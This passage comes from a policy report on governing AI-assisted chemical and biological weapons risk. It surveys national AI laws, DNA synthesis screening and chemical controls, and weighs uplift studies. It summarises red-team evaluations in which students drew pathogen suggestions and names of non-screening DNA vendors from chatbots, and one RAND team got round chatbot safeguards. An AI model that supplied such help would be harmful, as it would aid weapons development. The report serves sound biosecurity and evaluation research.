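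Japan relied on voluntary guidance. In its AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024, it asked developers of advanced AI systems to follow the G7's 2023 code of conduct, which lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the dangers to assess. The AI law that Japan passed in May 2025 has no penalties and does not mention chemical or biological weapons.

South Korea went furthest of the seven, but only after September 2024. Its parliament was considering several AI bills that month and passed a combined act in December, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest systems must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the government. An implementing decree set the threshold for these systems at 10²⁶ FLOP, which excludes every ordinary design tool. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

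The table includes these countries alongside the United Kingdom and China.

| Country | Main AI measure | Status in September 2024 | Chemical or biological weapons | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Testing by the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary; legislation promised | Tests covered both | No AI bill by November 2026; inspection powers proposed in a cybersecurity bill |
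| China | Interim measures on generative AI | Binding and in force | Not named; general duties on illegal content and users | An article on AI added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2026 |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Published on 9 September; not binding | Both named | Version 2.0 in September 2025, also not binding |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Bill in committee | Not named; general offence of causing serious harm | Died in January 2025 |
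| Australia | Voluntary AI Safety Standard and proposed mandatory guardrails | Both published on 5 September | Not named in the guardrails | Plan for separate mandatory guardrails dropped in December 2025 |
| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business | Not binding | Named in the G7 code that the guidelines refer to | AI law without penalties in May 2025 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Several bills before parliament | Not named in the final act | Passed in December 2024; in force since January 2026 |
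| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI | Not binding | Not one of its nine topics | Voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026 |
| India | Government advisory to online platforms | Issued in March 2024; legal force disputed | Not named | Voluntary guidelines in November 2025 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | In a Senate committee | Not on its lists of banned and high-risk uses | Passed by the Senate in December 2024 and sent to the lower house |

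Most of these countries had no AI law, so a person who used a chatbot to make a chemical or biological weapon would have faced only the ordinary weapons offences, and the chatbot's developer would usually have faced no legal consequences. China had an AI law in force that did not mention these weapons. A regulator could still have argued that its general wording covered them, but the law gave developers little idea of what to test. China and Japan also had guidance that named the weapons, which helped developers know what to look for, but regulators could not enforce it.

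This evidence cannot rule out comprehensive rules in some other country. The United States, the 27 members of the EU, the United Kingdom, China and the seven countries above make up 37 of the 193 members of the United Nations. The 2026 review that counted biological AI tools found them in 76 countries, so at least 39 countries with such tools are outside this group. One of them could have had a decree on dangerous uses of AI that English-language surveys missed. It would be surprising if that decree had covered chemical and biological weapons, both kinds of AI system and the materials, because governments with far larger AI industries and more specialised staff had not done so.

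## Were made-to-order DNA and dangerous chemicals controlled?

In September 2024, many countries controlled some dangerous chemicals and pathogens, but none seems to have required every seller of made-to-order DNA to check its orders. The United States had written screening rules for researchers who spent federal money, but they did not take effect until the following spring.

An AI system's designs or explanations cannot lead to harm until someone obtains the physical ingredients, which a careful seller can refuse to supply. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls the companies that make DNA to order "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists".

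Orders for DNA are easier to check than orders for chemicals. A DNA company builds each sequence individually, so it knows exactly what the customer wants. A chemical supplier sells standard products by the tonne to factories, farms and laboratories, and almost all of those customers buy them for ordinary reasons.

### How sellers screen DNA orders

Biologists once had to extract genes from living things. They can now order DNA or RNA from a company by sending it the sequence, or make DNA themselves in the laboratory with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser.

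To screen an order, the seller's software first compares the DNA sequence with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, known as a sequence of concern, staff check who the customer is, whether their institution is genuine and what the DNA is for. They then fill or refuse the order, and may report a suspicious one to the authorities. The seller also keeps records, which can help investigators trace DNA after an incident.

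Screening costs money. Gammack, who sells DNA himself, admits in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away revenue. Stricter matching catches more dangerous orders but also flags more harmless ones, which staff have to investigate.

Some DNA sellers have missed worrying orders or not looked for them. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that in 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed how easily they could order gene fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Neither the journalist nor the researchers made a virus.

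### The American framework of April 2024

In section 4.4(b) of his executive order on AI, President Biden directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework, which it released on 29 April 2024. OSTP's announcement, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), presented screening as a way to reduce the misuse of AI in biology.

OSTP (2024) asks companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to declare that they follow its framework, check orders for sequences of concern, check the customers who place such orders, report any of those orders that look illegitimate, keep screening records for at least three years, and protect their data from theft. Companies should also check anyone who buys a benchtop synthesiser.

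At first, a sequence of concern meant one that best matched a pathogen or toxin already on an American control list, unless a harmless organism also had it. From October 2026, the definition would also include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whichever organism they came from. The minimum length of DNA that sellers had to screen would also fall from 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA) to 50. These plans followed guidance in which the US health department recommended baseline standards for the whole industry (HHS, 2023).

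Federal agencies would require their grantees to buy only from sellers that followed the framework. Companies had no legal duty under it to screen, but those that refused would lose their federally funded customers. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, the agencies included the National Science Foundation and the departments of defense, agriculture and energy.

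The agencies originally had 180 days, until late October 2024, to impose this condition. In September, OSTP revised the framework and gave researchers until April 2025 to comply, so no grantee had to follow it yet.

The framework did not cover purchases made with private money, such as those by start-ups using investors' funds or hobbyists using their own. The president can attach conditions to federal grants but needs authority from Congress to regulate sales between private parties. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress for clearer authority because many commercial orders fell outside the funding rules but carried similar risks.

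The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reports an estimate that the federal government funded 75% of life sciences research as of late 2024, so the gap was smaller than it sounds, at least for research. A company that has to screen orders from federally funded customers may also find it simpler to screen everyone's. But the same centre notes that some companies, including American ones, skip screening to save money, and a company with no federally funded customers had no new reason to start.

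The framework also relied on trust. A seller could qualify by stating on its website that it followed the rules, and OSTP set up no inspections to verify this.

### Voluntary screening in other countries

DNA companies were writing their own rules long before 2024. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, use a common protocol for checking sequences and customers, and the International Organization for Standardization has a voluntary standard that covers screening. Gammack, whose company screens its orders, considers the consortium's protocol useful but "largely an honor system". He points out that responsible companies pay for screening and can lose orders to providers that skip it.

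The British government published its own screening guidance in October 2024, just after this report's cutoff date. The guidance was voluntary and covered both buyers and sellers of DNA and synthesisers.

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reviewed national rules and found no country that legally required screening. Only the United States and the United Kingdom had issued official guidance. The article came out in April 2026, but it is also good evidence for 2024, because a country that required screening then would probably not have dropped the requirement so soon. The survey is by one legal scholar and might have missed a decree in a small country.

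Other laws also applied to some genetic material. France's rules on dangerous microorganisms and toxins now include synthetic genetic material, but the government has not told sellers how to screen for it. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess certain pathogens, toxins and some of their genetic material. It is binding, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes it as the only part of federal biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties. A company could break the law by selling such material to an unregistered buyer, so it had a reason to check for listed agents. But the programme didn't require companies to screen every order.

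Export controls also pushed sellers towards screening, but only for foreign orders. In Singapore, for example, export law covers synthetic genetic material from listed pathogens, while the law on domestic use lists only natural ones. The 2021 Global Health Security Index found that more than 100 of the 195 countries it assessed had no biosecurity framework.

Governments had an economic reason to hesitate to require screening. Small companies can struggle to afford the software and expert staff, and a country that acts alone may send its companies' customers abroad. But a legal duty to screen would help responsible sellers by making their competitors bear the same costs. It would also give sellers a legal basis for asking customers what the DNA is for.

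### Controls on chemicals

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must monitor the chemicals on its schedules. But many other toxic chemicals are ordinary industrial goods, so countries also need rules on who can buy them and how factories guard them.

The main American programme for guarding dangerous chemicals, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, had lapsed by September 2024. Congress had authorised it in 2006 to stop terrorists from attacking chemical plants or stealing from them. Sites had to tell the Department of Homeland Security if they held enough of any of more than 300 listed chemicals, which included ingredients for chemical weapons. About 3,200 sites the department judged high-risk also had to adopt a security plan, admit inspectors and let the government check their staff against its terrorist watchlist.

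The programme expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The department could no longer enforce the security plans, inspect sites or check new employees. Many companies presumably kept their fences and locks, since theft would cost them money, and other chemical safety laws still applied. No law appears to have restored the programme since.

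The EU's best-known rules on chemical sales are meant to prevent home-made bombs. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bans sales to the public of certain ingredients for explosives above a set concentration, although member states may license some buyers. Businesses and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Some of the restricted chemicals are also poisonous or corrosive, but legislators chose them for their use in explosives, so the regulation leaves out many toxic chemicals.

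Under Britain's Poisons Act 1972, as amended, a member of the public needs a Home Office licence to buy certain poisons or explosives precursors, and sellers must report suspicious purchases. China bars private individuals from buying highly toxic chemicals, apart from some pesticides, and requires companies to show a permit or licence to buy them. These rules were binding in September 2024, so a person with a dangerous recipe from a chatbot would have had more trouble buying some poisons than some kinds of DNA.

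### Did these controls take account of AI?

The American DNA framework's planned extension of screening to unlisted sequences would have partly addressed the fear that checks against known pathogens could miss AI-designed proteins. OSTP also wanted regular reviews of the framework to consider progress in predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does.

The chemical rules did not mention AI, but a licensing rule for a poison works the same way whether a person or an AI suggested it. However, AI could change which chemicals need a licence, and a government preparing for this would have to review its lists more often. Neither the American programme nor the EU regulation had a review tied to progress in AI.

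For biology, the United States did better than the EU or China on the working test's fifth condition, controls on materials, because Biden's order dealt with AI models and synthetic DNA together. For chemicals, the department that the order asked to study AI-enabled threats had lost its security programme three months before the order.

### The replacement American policy

The funding condition was due to begin on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a government web page, said an update would follow once the new version was ready. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a replacement. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) could not determine whether one had been issued.

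It was unclear whether the old framework still applied. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) treats Trump's order as having cancelled the funding requirements. But on 2 October 2026, Ram was still warning DNA companies that the stricter standard would take effect on 13 October and that the government had not issued the guidance needed to apply it.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It will take full effect in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The new policy is considerably stricter than the old framework but still works through federal funding.

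| | Framework of April 2024 | Policy of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Researchers using federal life sciences funds | Recipients of federal life sciences funds |
| Proof that a seller screens | The seller's own statement | Certification, with screening software that NIST has verified |
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
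| How long sellers keep records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Customer checks, with built-in screening from October 2026 | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Penalties for buyers | Left to each agency's funding terms | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

The new policy also links compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A violation by one researcher can count against the institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise what their laboratories buy.

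According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report that relays coverage in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he was not sure that NIST, which must write the standards and test the software, would get enough money to do so in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought DNA screening was necessary but only one measure among many, and she wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

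The policy still leaves out private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the policy encourages screening of all orders but provides no way to enforce this. A later president could change the policy without Congress's approval.

The policy also does little to regulate AI itself. The Congressional Research Service observes that it places duties on DNA sellers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools. A separate White House policy of July 2026 restricts research that would create certain dangerous agents, including agents that scientists first designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational work, such as building a design tool, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved. Under both policies, the main controls apply when someone tries to turn a design into a physical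 thing.

### Bills to make screening mandatory

In July 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would have directed the health department to make screening compulsory for every seller of made-to-order DNA. It did not pass.

The leading successor is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, joined by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make DNA companies screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). According to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the bill would cover every provider that sells to American customers and would test them with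 audits and mock attacks. The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197.

Requiring DNA companies to screen orders has unusually broad support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that in June, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. The AI executives are probably right, but the rule is easy for them to support because the burden falls mainly on DNA companies.

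Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants lawmakers to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. California's Assembly Bill 1864 sought similar requirements within the state, but Gammack prefers a national law to a patchwork of state ones.

### Proposals in Europe and the position in China

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that anyone who supplies listed sequences of concern in the EU, including sellers based elsewhere, would have to verify the customer and the intended use. The proposal also covers benchtop synthesisers. Unlike the American policy, it would apply regardless of how the purchase was funded. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to it before it can take effect.

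New Zealand has also considered a mandatory scheme. The British guidance was still voluntary in April 2026, although *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) includes the United Kingdom among the places with initiatives parallel to the American one. Hopkins argues that American market-access rules could spread screening worldwide without a treaty, because foreign companies would adopt it to keep their American customers. This seems plausible for large exporters, but less likely for companies that sell mostly at home. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that many providers, particularly in poorer countries, had no explicit duty to screen.

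China matters most here because it has about 34% of the world's DNA providers, according to ChinaTalk. China's Biosecurity Law appears to cover synthetic genes as well as natural pathogens, but the government had not issued screening guidance by April 2026, and no later Chinese rule requiring screening has come to light. If the EU adopts the Biotech Act, Chinese companies will have to check their European customers, but the act will not apply to their sales in China.

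## Was the evidence strong enough to justify binding rules?

By September 2024, the evidence was strong enough to justify making the largest AI developers test whether their models could help with chemical or biological weapons and report the results, but it did not show that AI had made such an attack more likely. The few public studies were small and mostly about biology. They tested whether people could find information or write a plan, and no published study had tested whether a chatbot helped beginners with laboratory work.

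Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a baseline such as internet search. A chatbot can give an alarming answer and still provide no uplift if a search engine would have produced the same information.

### The studies available in September 2024

The first study to attract wide attention, published in 2022, used drug-discovery software rather than a chatbot and produced 40,000 virtual molecules. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for medicines, ran it in 2021 as a thought experiment for a Swiss arms control conference. The company worked with King's College London and the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss federal institute for protection against weapons of mass destruction. The software normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic, but this time the company told it to look for them. According to Reinhold and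 colleagues, the search took no more than six hours, and its results included the nerve agent VX and new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity.

Nobody made or tested the new molecules, so the predictions may be wrong, but the exercise showed that people could easily use drug-design software for a harmful purpose. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, treats that ease of misuse as a hazard whether or not these molecules were toxic. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, called the result a wake-up call, but added that traditional chemical weapons would be easier to make than new ones because chemists already know how to make them. Cédric Invernizzi of the Spiez Laboratory co-wrote both this article and the original paper, so the caution came partly from one of the people behind the experiment.

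*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without a scientific background tried to get chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens, explained in outline how laboratories can produce them from synthetic DNA, and named DNA companies unlikely to screen orders. Soice and colleagues concluded that once somebody had credibly identified a pandemic agent, language models would make it widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

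The exercise can't support that conclusion because it had no comparison group using only a search engine, and nobody attempted any laboratory work. It was good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 would answer such questions.

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink considered it an open question whether chatbots taught people about dangerous biology any better than search engines did. He thought they might come to do so, because a chatbot can gather and explain scattered information and can also mention problems that the user didn't know to ask about. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. One theory is that it failed because its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces.

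The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran a more careful test with models available in summer 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and another eight also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

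Experts gave the plans from teams with a chatbot an average score of 3.30, and those from teams without one 3.52. Chance could easily produce a difference that small (p = 0.64), and the experts rated no plan satisfactory. One of the chatbots refused so many questions that its users mostly went back to the internet. RAND also gave chatbots to three extra teams with unusual skills. Two of these teams had little experience of biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last. The third was expert at getting round chatbots' safeguards and produced the best of all 15 plans, but it succeeded mainly by reading the scientific literature.

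With only four teams in the comparison group, RAND could have detected only a large effect. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that the results are compatible with anything from a chatbot making a plan more than a point worse to making it about 0.8 points better. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, discussed the study's limitations and quoted its conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. An experiment with 12 main teams is too small to support that conclusion. In the report itself, Mouton and colleagues were more careful and acknowledged that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

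On 31 January 2024, OpenAI published a larger experiment, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

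In OpenAI's experiment, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, although OpenAI thought the model might have helped the biologists somewhat. The experiment measured answers to written questions, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that anyone could use the answers. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and outsiders had no access to the research version.

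On 12 September, OpenAI published the system card for its o1 models, the last important piece of evidence before the end of the month. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI rated the new models "medium" for CBRN risk, having rated GPT-4o "low" the month before. It found that the o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but did not think they enabled beginners to create one, because the work requires practical laboratory skills. OpenAI's own policy allowed it to release models rated medium.

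Legislators could read in the card that a leading developer judged its newest model to be of some help, at least to people who already had expertise. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 seventeen days after the card was published.

*AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) mentions that scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory had been studying since July how GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, such as keeping cells alive. This study would provide more direct evidence, but no results were available by September.

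### Very little evidence on chemical weapons

Marc-Michael Blum, in his chapter for Reinhold and colleagues, found no public study that set out to assess the risk of AI helping someone with chemical weapons. Researchers had neglected chemical weapons even though these were the type that people used. In recent years attackers had poisoned Sergei Skripal and Alexei Navalny with nerve agents, and the Syrian government had used sarin and chlorine many times. OpenAI said in the o1 system card that it focused on biology because biological threats had the lowest barriers to entry, a claim that Blum called "highly debateable and probably wrong".

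The nearest thing to an exception was the UK AI Safety Institute's May 2024 test, in which several models answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral-level training. The test covered knowledge, but the institute did not compare how people performed with and without a model. The Collaborations Pharmaceuticals exercise also covered chemistry, but only the design of molecules. Blum pointed out that AI might be more useful for other parts of the work, such as finding ways around export controls, and nobody had published a test of that.

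Lawmakers who treated chemical and biological weapons alike therefore had to infer the chemical risk from evidence about biology. The inference is reasonable for a general-purpose chatbot, because a model that can explain biology to a beginner can probably explain chemistry too. But toxic industrial chemicals are fairly easy to get, so an attacker might need less help with them than with a virus, and at a different stage.

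### The case for waiting

Filippa Lentzos also co-wrote the 2022 paper on toxic molecules, and she later wrote the chapter on biological weapons for Reinhold and colleagues. By then she thought much of the public discussion went beyond the evidence. She called the period after the MIT exercise one of "hyperbole" and said the risk that chatbots would help non-experts misuse biology was hypothetical.

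Lentzos mainly argues that biological weapons are hard to make even after someone obtains the pathogen. Living organisms change and react unpredictably to handling, and a weapons maker learns to manage them through long trial and error. The maker also needs a way to deliver the pathogen. People tend to underestimate these difficulties because they assume that obtaining the material is the hardest step, as it is for nuclear weapons, and pathogens are much easier to obtain than uranium or plutonium. Lentzos argues that if biological weapons were easy to make, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded.

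The historical record supports her. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, of which 36 used a biological weapon. The median number of deaths in those 36 attacks was zero. Blum makes a similar point about chemical weapons. Islamic State had considerable resources, but the sulfur mustard it produced was of poor quality, and the group never used it with much success.

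Vijay Pande, who runs a life sciences fund of more than $3 billion at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in a December 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article that restricting AI's ability to understand biology and chemistry would be far more dangerous than the risk of bioterrorism. He had also dismissed the Collaborations Pharmaceuticals exercise on the grounds that toxic molecules are easy to find and that avoiding them is part of what makes drug design hard.

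Pande has an obvious financial interest, but he may still be right about medicine. He is less convincing about toxicity. Blum replied that chemical weapons need both extremely high toxicity and physical properties that make them usable, and that the Cold War powers produced fewer than ten agents in significant quantities. Designing a good chemical weapon may be about as hard as designing a good drug. If so, software that speeds up drug design could also help people design weapons.

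Blum advised drafting rules but not yet adopting them, mainly because he feared that early rules would age badly. He wanted European governments to agree in advance on which developments would bring the rules into force. He was also suspicious of AI companies that asked for early regulation, since they might be hoping for a weak law. A law that hurt European competitiveness would probably not last long. The EU's later postponement of its high-risk rules gives him some support on this point.

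### The case for acting early

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for controls on powerful AI, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter argued that developers should build such systems only once they were confident the risks would be manageable. The institute then recommended that governments require independent audits, regulate access to computing power and make developers liable for harm. Cheng and McKernon of Convergence Analysis also wanted much stronger rules.

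This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, while Lentzos's and Blum's approach requires the people who want a new rule to show that it is needed. The choice is difficult because the two mistakes have such different consequences. A company that has to test a harmless model loses some time and money, but if a government fails to require a test of a dangerous one, the first clear evidence could be an attack. If developers publish a model's weights while the government waits, nobody can recall the copies.

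Supporters of early rules can also answer the argument from history. Terrorists have rarely succeeded with biological weapons because the work is hard, and supporters worry that AI could make it easier. If it does, the past failure rate is a poor guide to future risk. Lentzos would reply that the missing skill is practical and that nobody learns it by reading. The disagreement depended heavily on whether AI could help people do the practical work, but in 2024 neither side had a laboratory experiment to support its view.

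The RAND and OpenAI studies found no significant uplift, but they were too small to rule out a moderate one, and they used models from 2023. Sceptics can fairly answer that no public experiment had demonstrated the lower barriers that Convergence Analysis asserted.

Some rules need much stronger evidence than others, though both sides tend to write about regulation as if it were a single thing. Banning a type of model, or requiring a licence to release one, could deprive patients of new medicines, so a government should have good reason to expect real harm before doing either. A duty to test the largest models and tell the government the results is much less burdensome. It wouldn't stop a chemist from using AI to look for a drug, so Pande's objection largely doesn't apply.

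A legal duty on companies to share information would also help with the lack of evidence that Blum and Lentzos complain about. Blum wanted the EU to fund studies and develop reliable ways of rating the risks. But Mouton and colleagues note that much of the expertise needed to assess these threats is inside the companies, which also control access to unreleased models. Without a legal duty, governments learn only what the companies choose to tell them.

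Blum's warning still applies to how such a duty is written. In 2024, there was no agreed method for testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and a law prescribing that year's methods would now be out of date. Legislators could avoid this by setting the duty in law and leaving the methods to a technical body, much as the EU did with its code of practice.

Testing can't solve every problem either. Blum gives the example of someone who asks how to spray farmland efficiently. A chatbot can't reliably distinguish a farmer from a terrorist, so even a well-tested model with good safeguards will sometimes help the wrong person.

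### Why design tools are harder to regulate

The case for requiring developers to test their models is strongest for a handful of rich companies with very large models. It is much weaker for biological design tools, most of which are too small to reach any legal threshold. Specialised testing could easily cost more than the roughly $10,000 spent training RoseTTAFold. Many of the developers are academics who publish their code, and they may have no one on the project who knows about weapons.

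Design tools are also harder to test in principle. An expert can check a chatbot's answers against existing knowledge, but a design tool's most worrying outputs would be new. The only sure way to test a design is to build it, and building a more dangerous virus to test software would be reckless and possibly illegal.

Even with perfect tests, governments would have to decide which abilities to allow. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, an article from June 2026, gives the example of a model that can design antibodies against influenza, an ability someone could misuse to help a virus attach to human cells. Other models increasingly predict how mutations affect which species a virus can infect, which scientists once had to study in animals. Public health agencies want these predictions for early warning, but they might also guide an attacker.

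Biologists have argued for decades about which experiments are worth the risk, and the same argument now applies to software. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) addresses which abilities should cause concern. Starting with those abilities seems better than regulating every tool that works with proteins, since most of these tools are harmless. But legislators in September 2024 had no agreed list of abilities to put in a law.

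Scientists had begun to regulate themselves instead. In March 2024, leading protein designers published voluntary commitments, including a promise to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. Some developers also left sensitive data out of training. Evo's developers, for example, trained their model on genomes but excluded those of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. These steps were sensible, but developers who disagreed could ignore them.

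*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes reviewing the risks and benefits of such models early in their development. This could suit universities, where funders already review projects and can attach conditions before publication. It would be harder to apply to a start-up with private investors.

The evidence that design tools were dangerous was also thinner than the evidence on chatbots. Lentzos noted that biological data are often incomplete or poor, which limits what a model can learn, and that scientists still have to confirm its predictions by experiment. In 2024, she could fairly say that no data showed the feared misuse.

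Two results from 2025 make the concern less hypothetical. Researchers used genome models to design new bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and some of the designs worked when they built them. Bacteriophages don't infect people, but *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* mentions concern that similar methods could work for small viruses with pandemic potential. A team led by Microsoft found that AI-redesigned versions of known harmful proteins could get past some of the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. The team worked only on computers, and a software update then caught most of the redesigned versions.

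Neither result shows that a beginner could use a design tool to make a weapon. The bacteriophage work needed a skilled laboratory. But the Microsoft result is a good reason to keep improving DNA screening, which applies to every customer whichever tool they used. For design tools, improving screening was probably a better use of legislators' time in 2024 than creating a licensing system for protein models.

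### What later evidence has changed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against CBRN misuse, including filters to block dangerous answers and better protection of the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model passed its danger threshold, but could no longer rule this out. In a small trial, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those written by people with only the internet. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies did the same that year.

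The people with the best access to the models had therefore become more worried since the o1 card. Supporters of waiting can point out that the companies acted without being legally required to. But each company set its own threshold and judged its own model, and a competitor could have decided differently. The phrase "could not rule out" also expresses uncertainty and doesn't establish that the model would have helped a real attacker.

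Some researchers thought the question was settled. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that current models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. RAND published both this paper and the 2024 study that found no effect. The two don't necessarily conflict, because the models had improved a great deal in between. But Brent and McKelvey drew on examples of what the models could do, and a user who gets a good answer from a model may still fail at the experiment.

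*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the first large laboratory trial, tested this directly. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to use either chatbots and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they tried to teach themselves a set of tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe stand-ins and with no help from staff. The chatbots came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

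The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with chatbots did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). In the chatbot group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant. People with chatbots also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

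Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore have been anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group would finish them.

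These results support Lentzos's view that practical skill is important. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Chatbot users also became less convinced over time that the models were helping them. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of the MIT exercise.

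The trial is weaker evidence against regulation. It shows that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. That is somewhat reassuring, but participants worked alone in a laboratory that supplied the equipment and materials, and the trial didn't cover trained scientists, organised groups or chemical weapons. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and was consulted on parts of the design, but had no authority over the design.

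Tests on computers still can't fill this gap. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 beginners on tasks ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming. Such experiments can usefully measure knowledge and computer skills, but the laboratory trial suggests that these may be poor guides to what someone can do at a bench.

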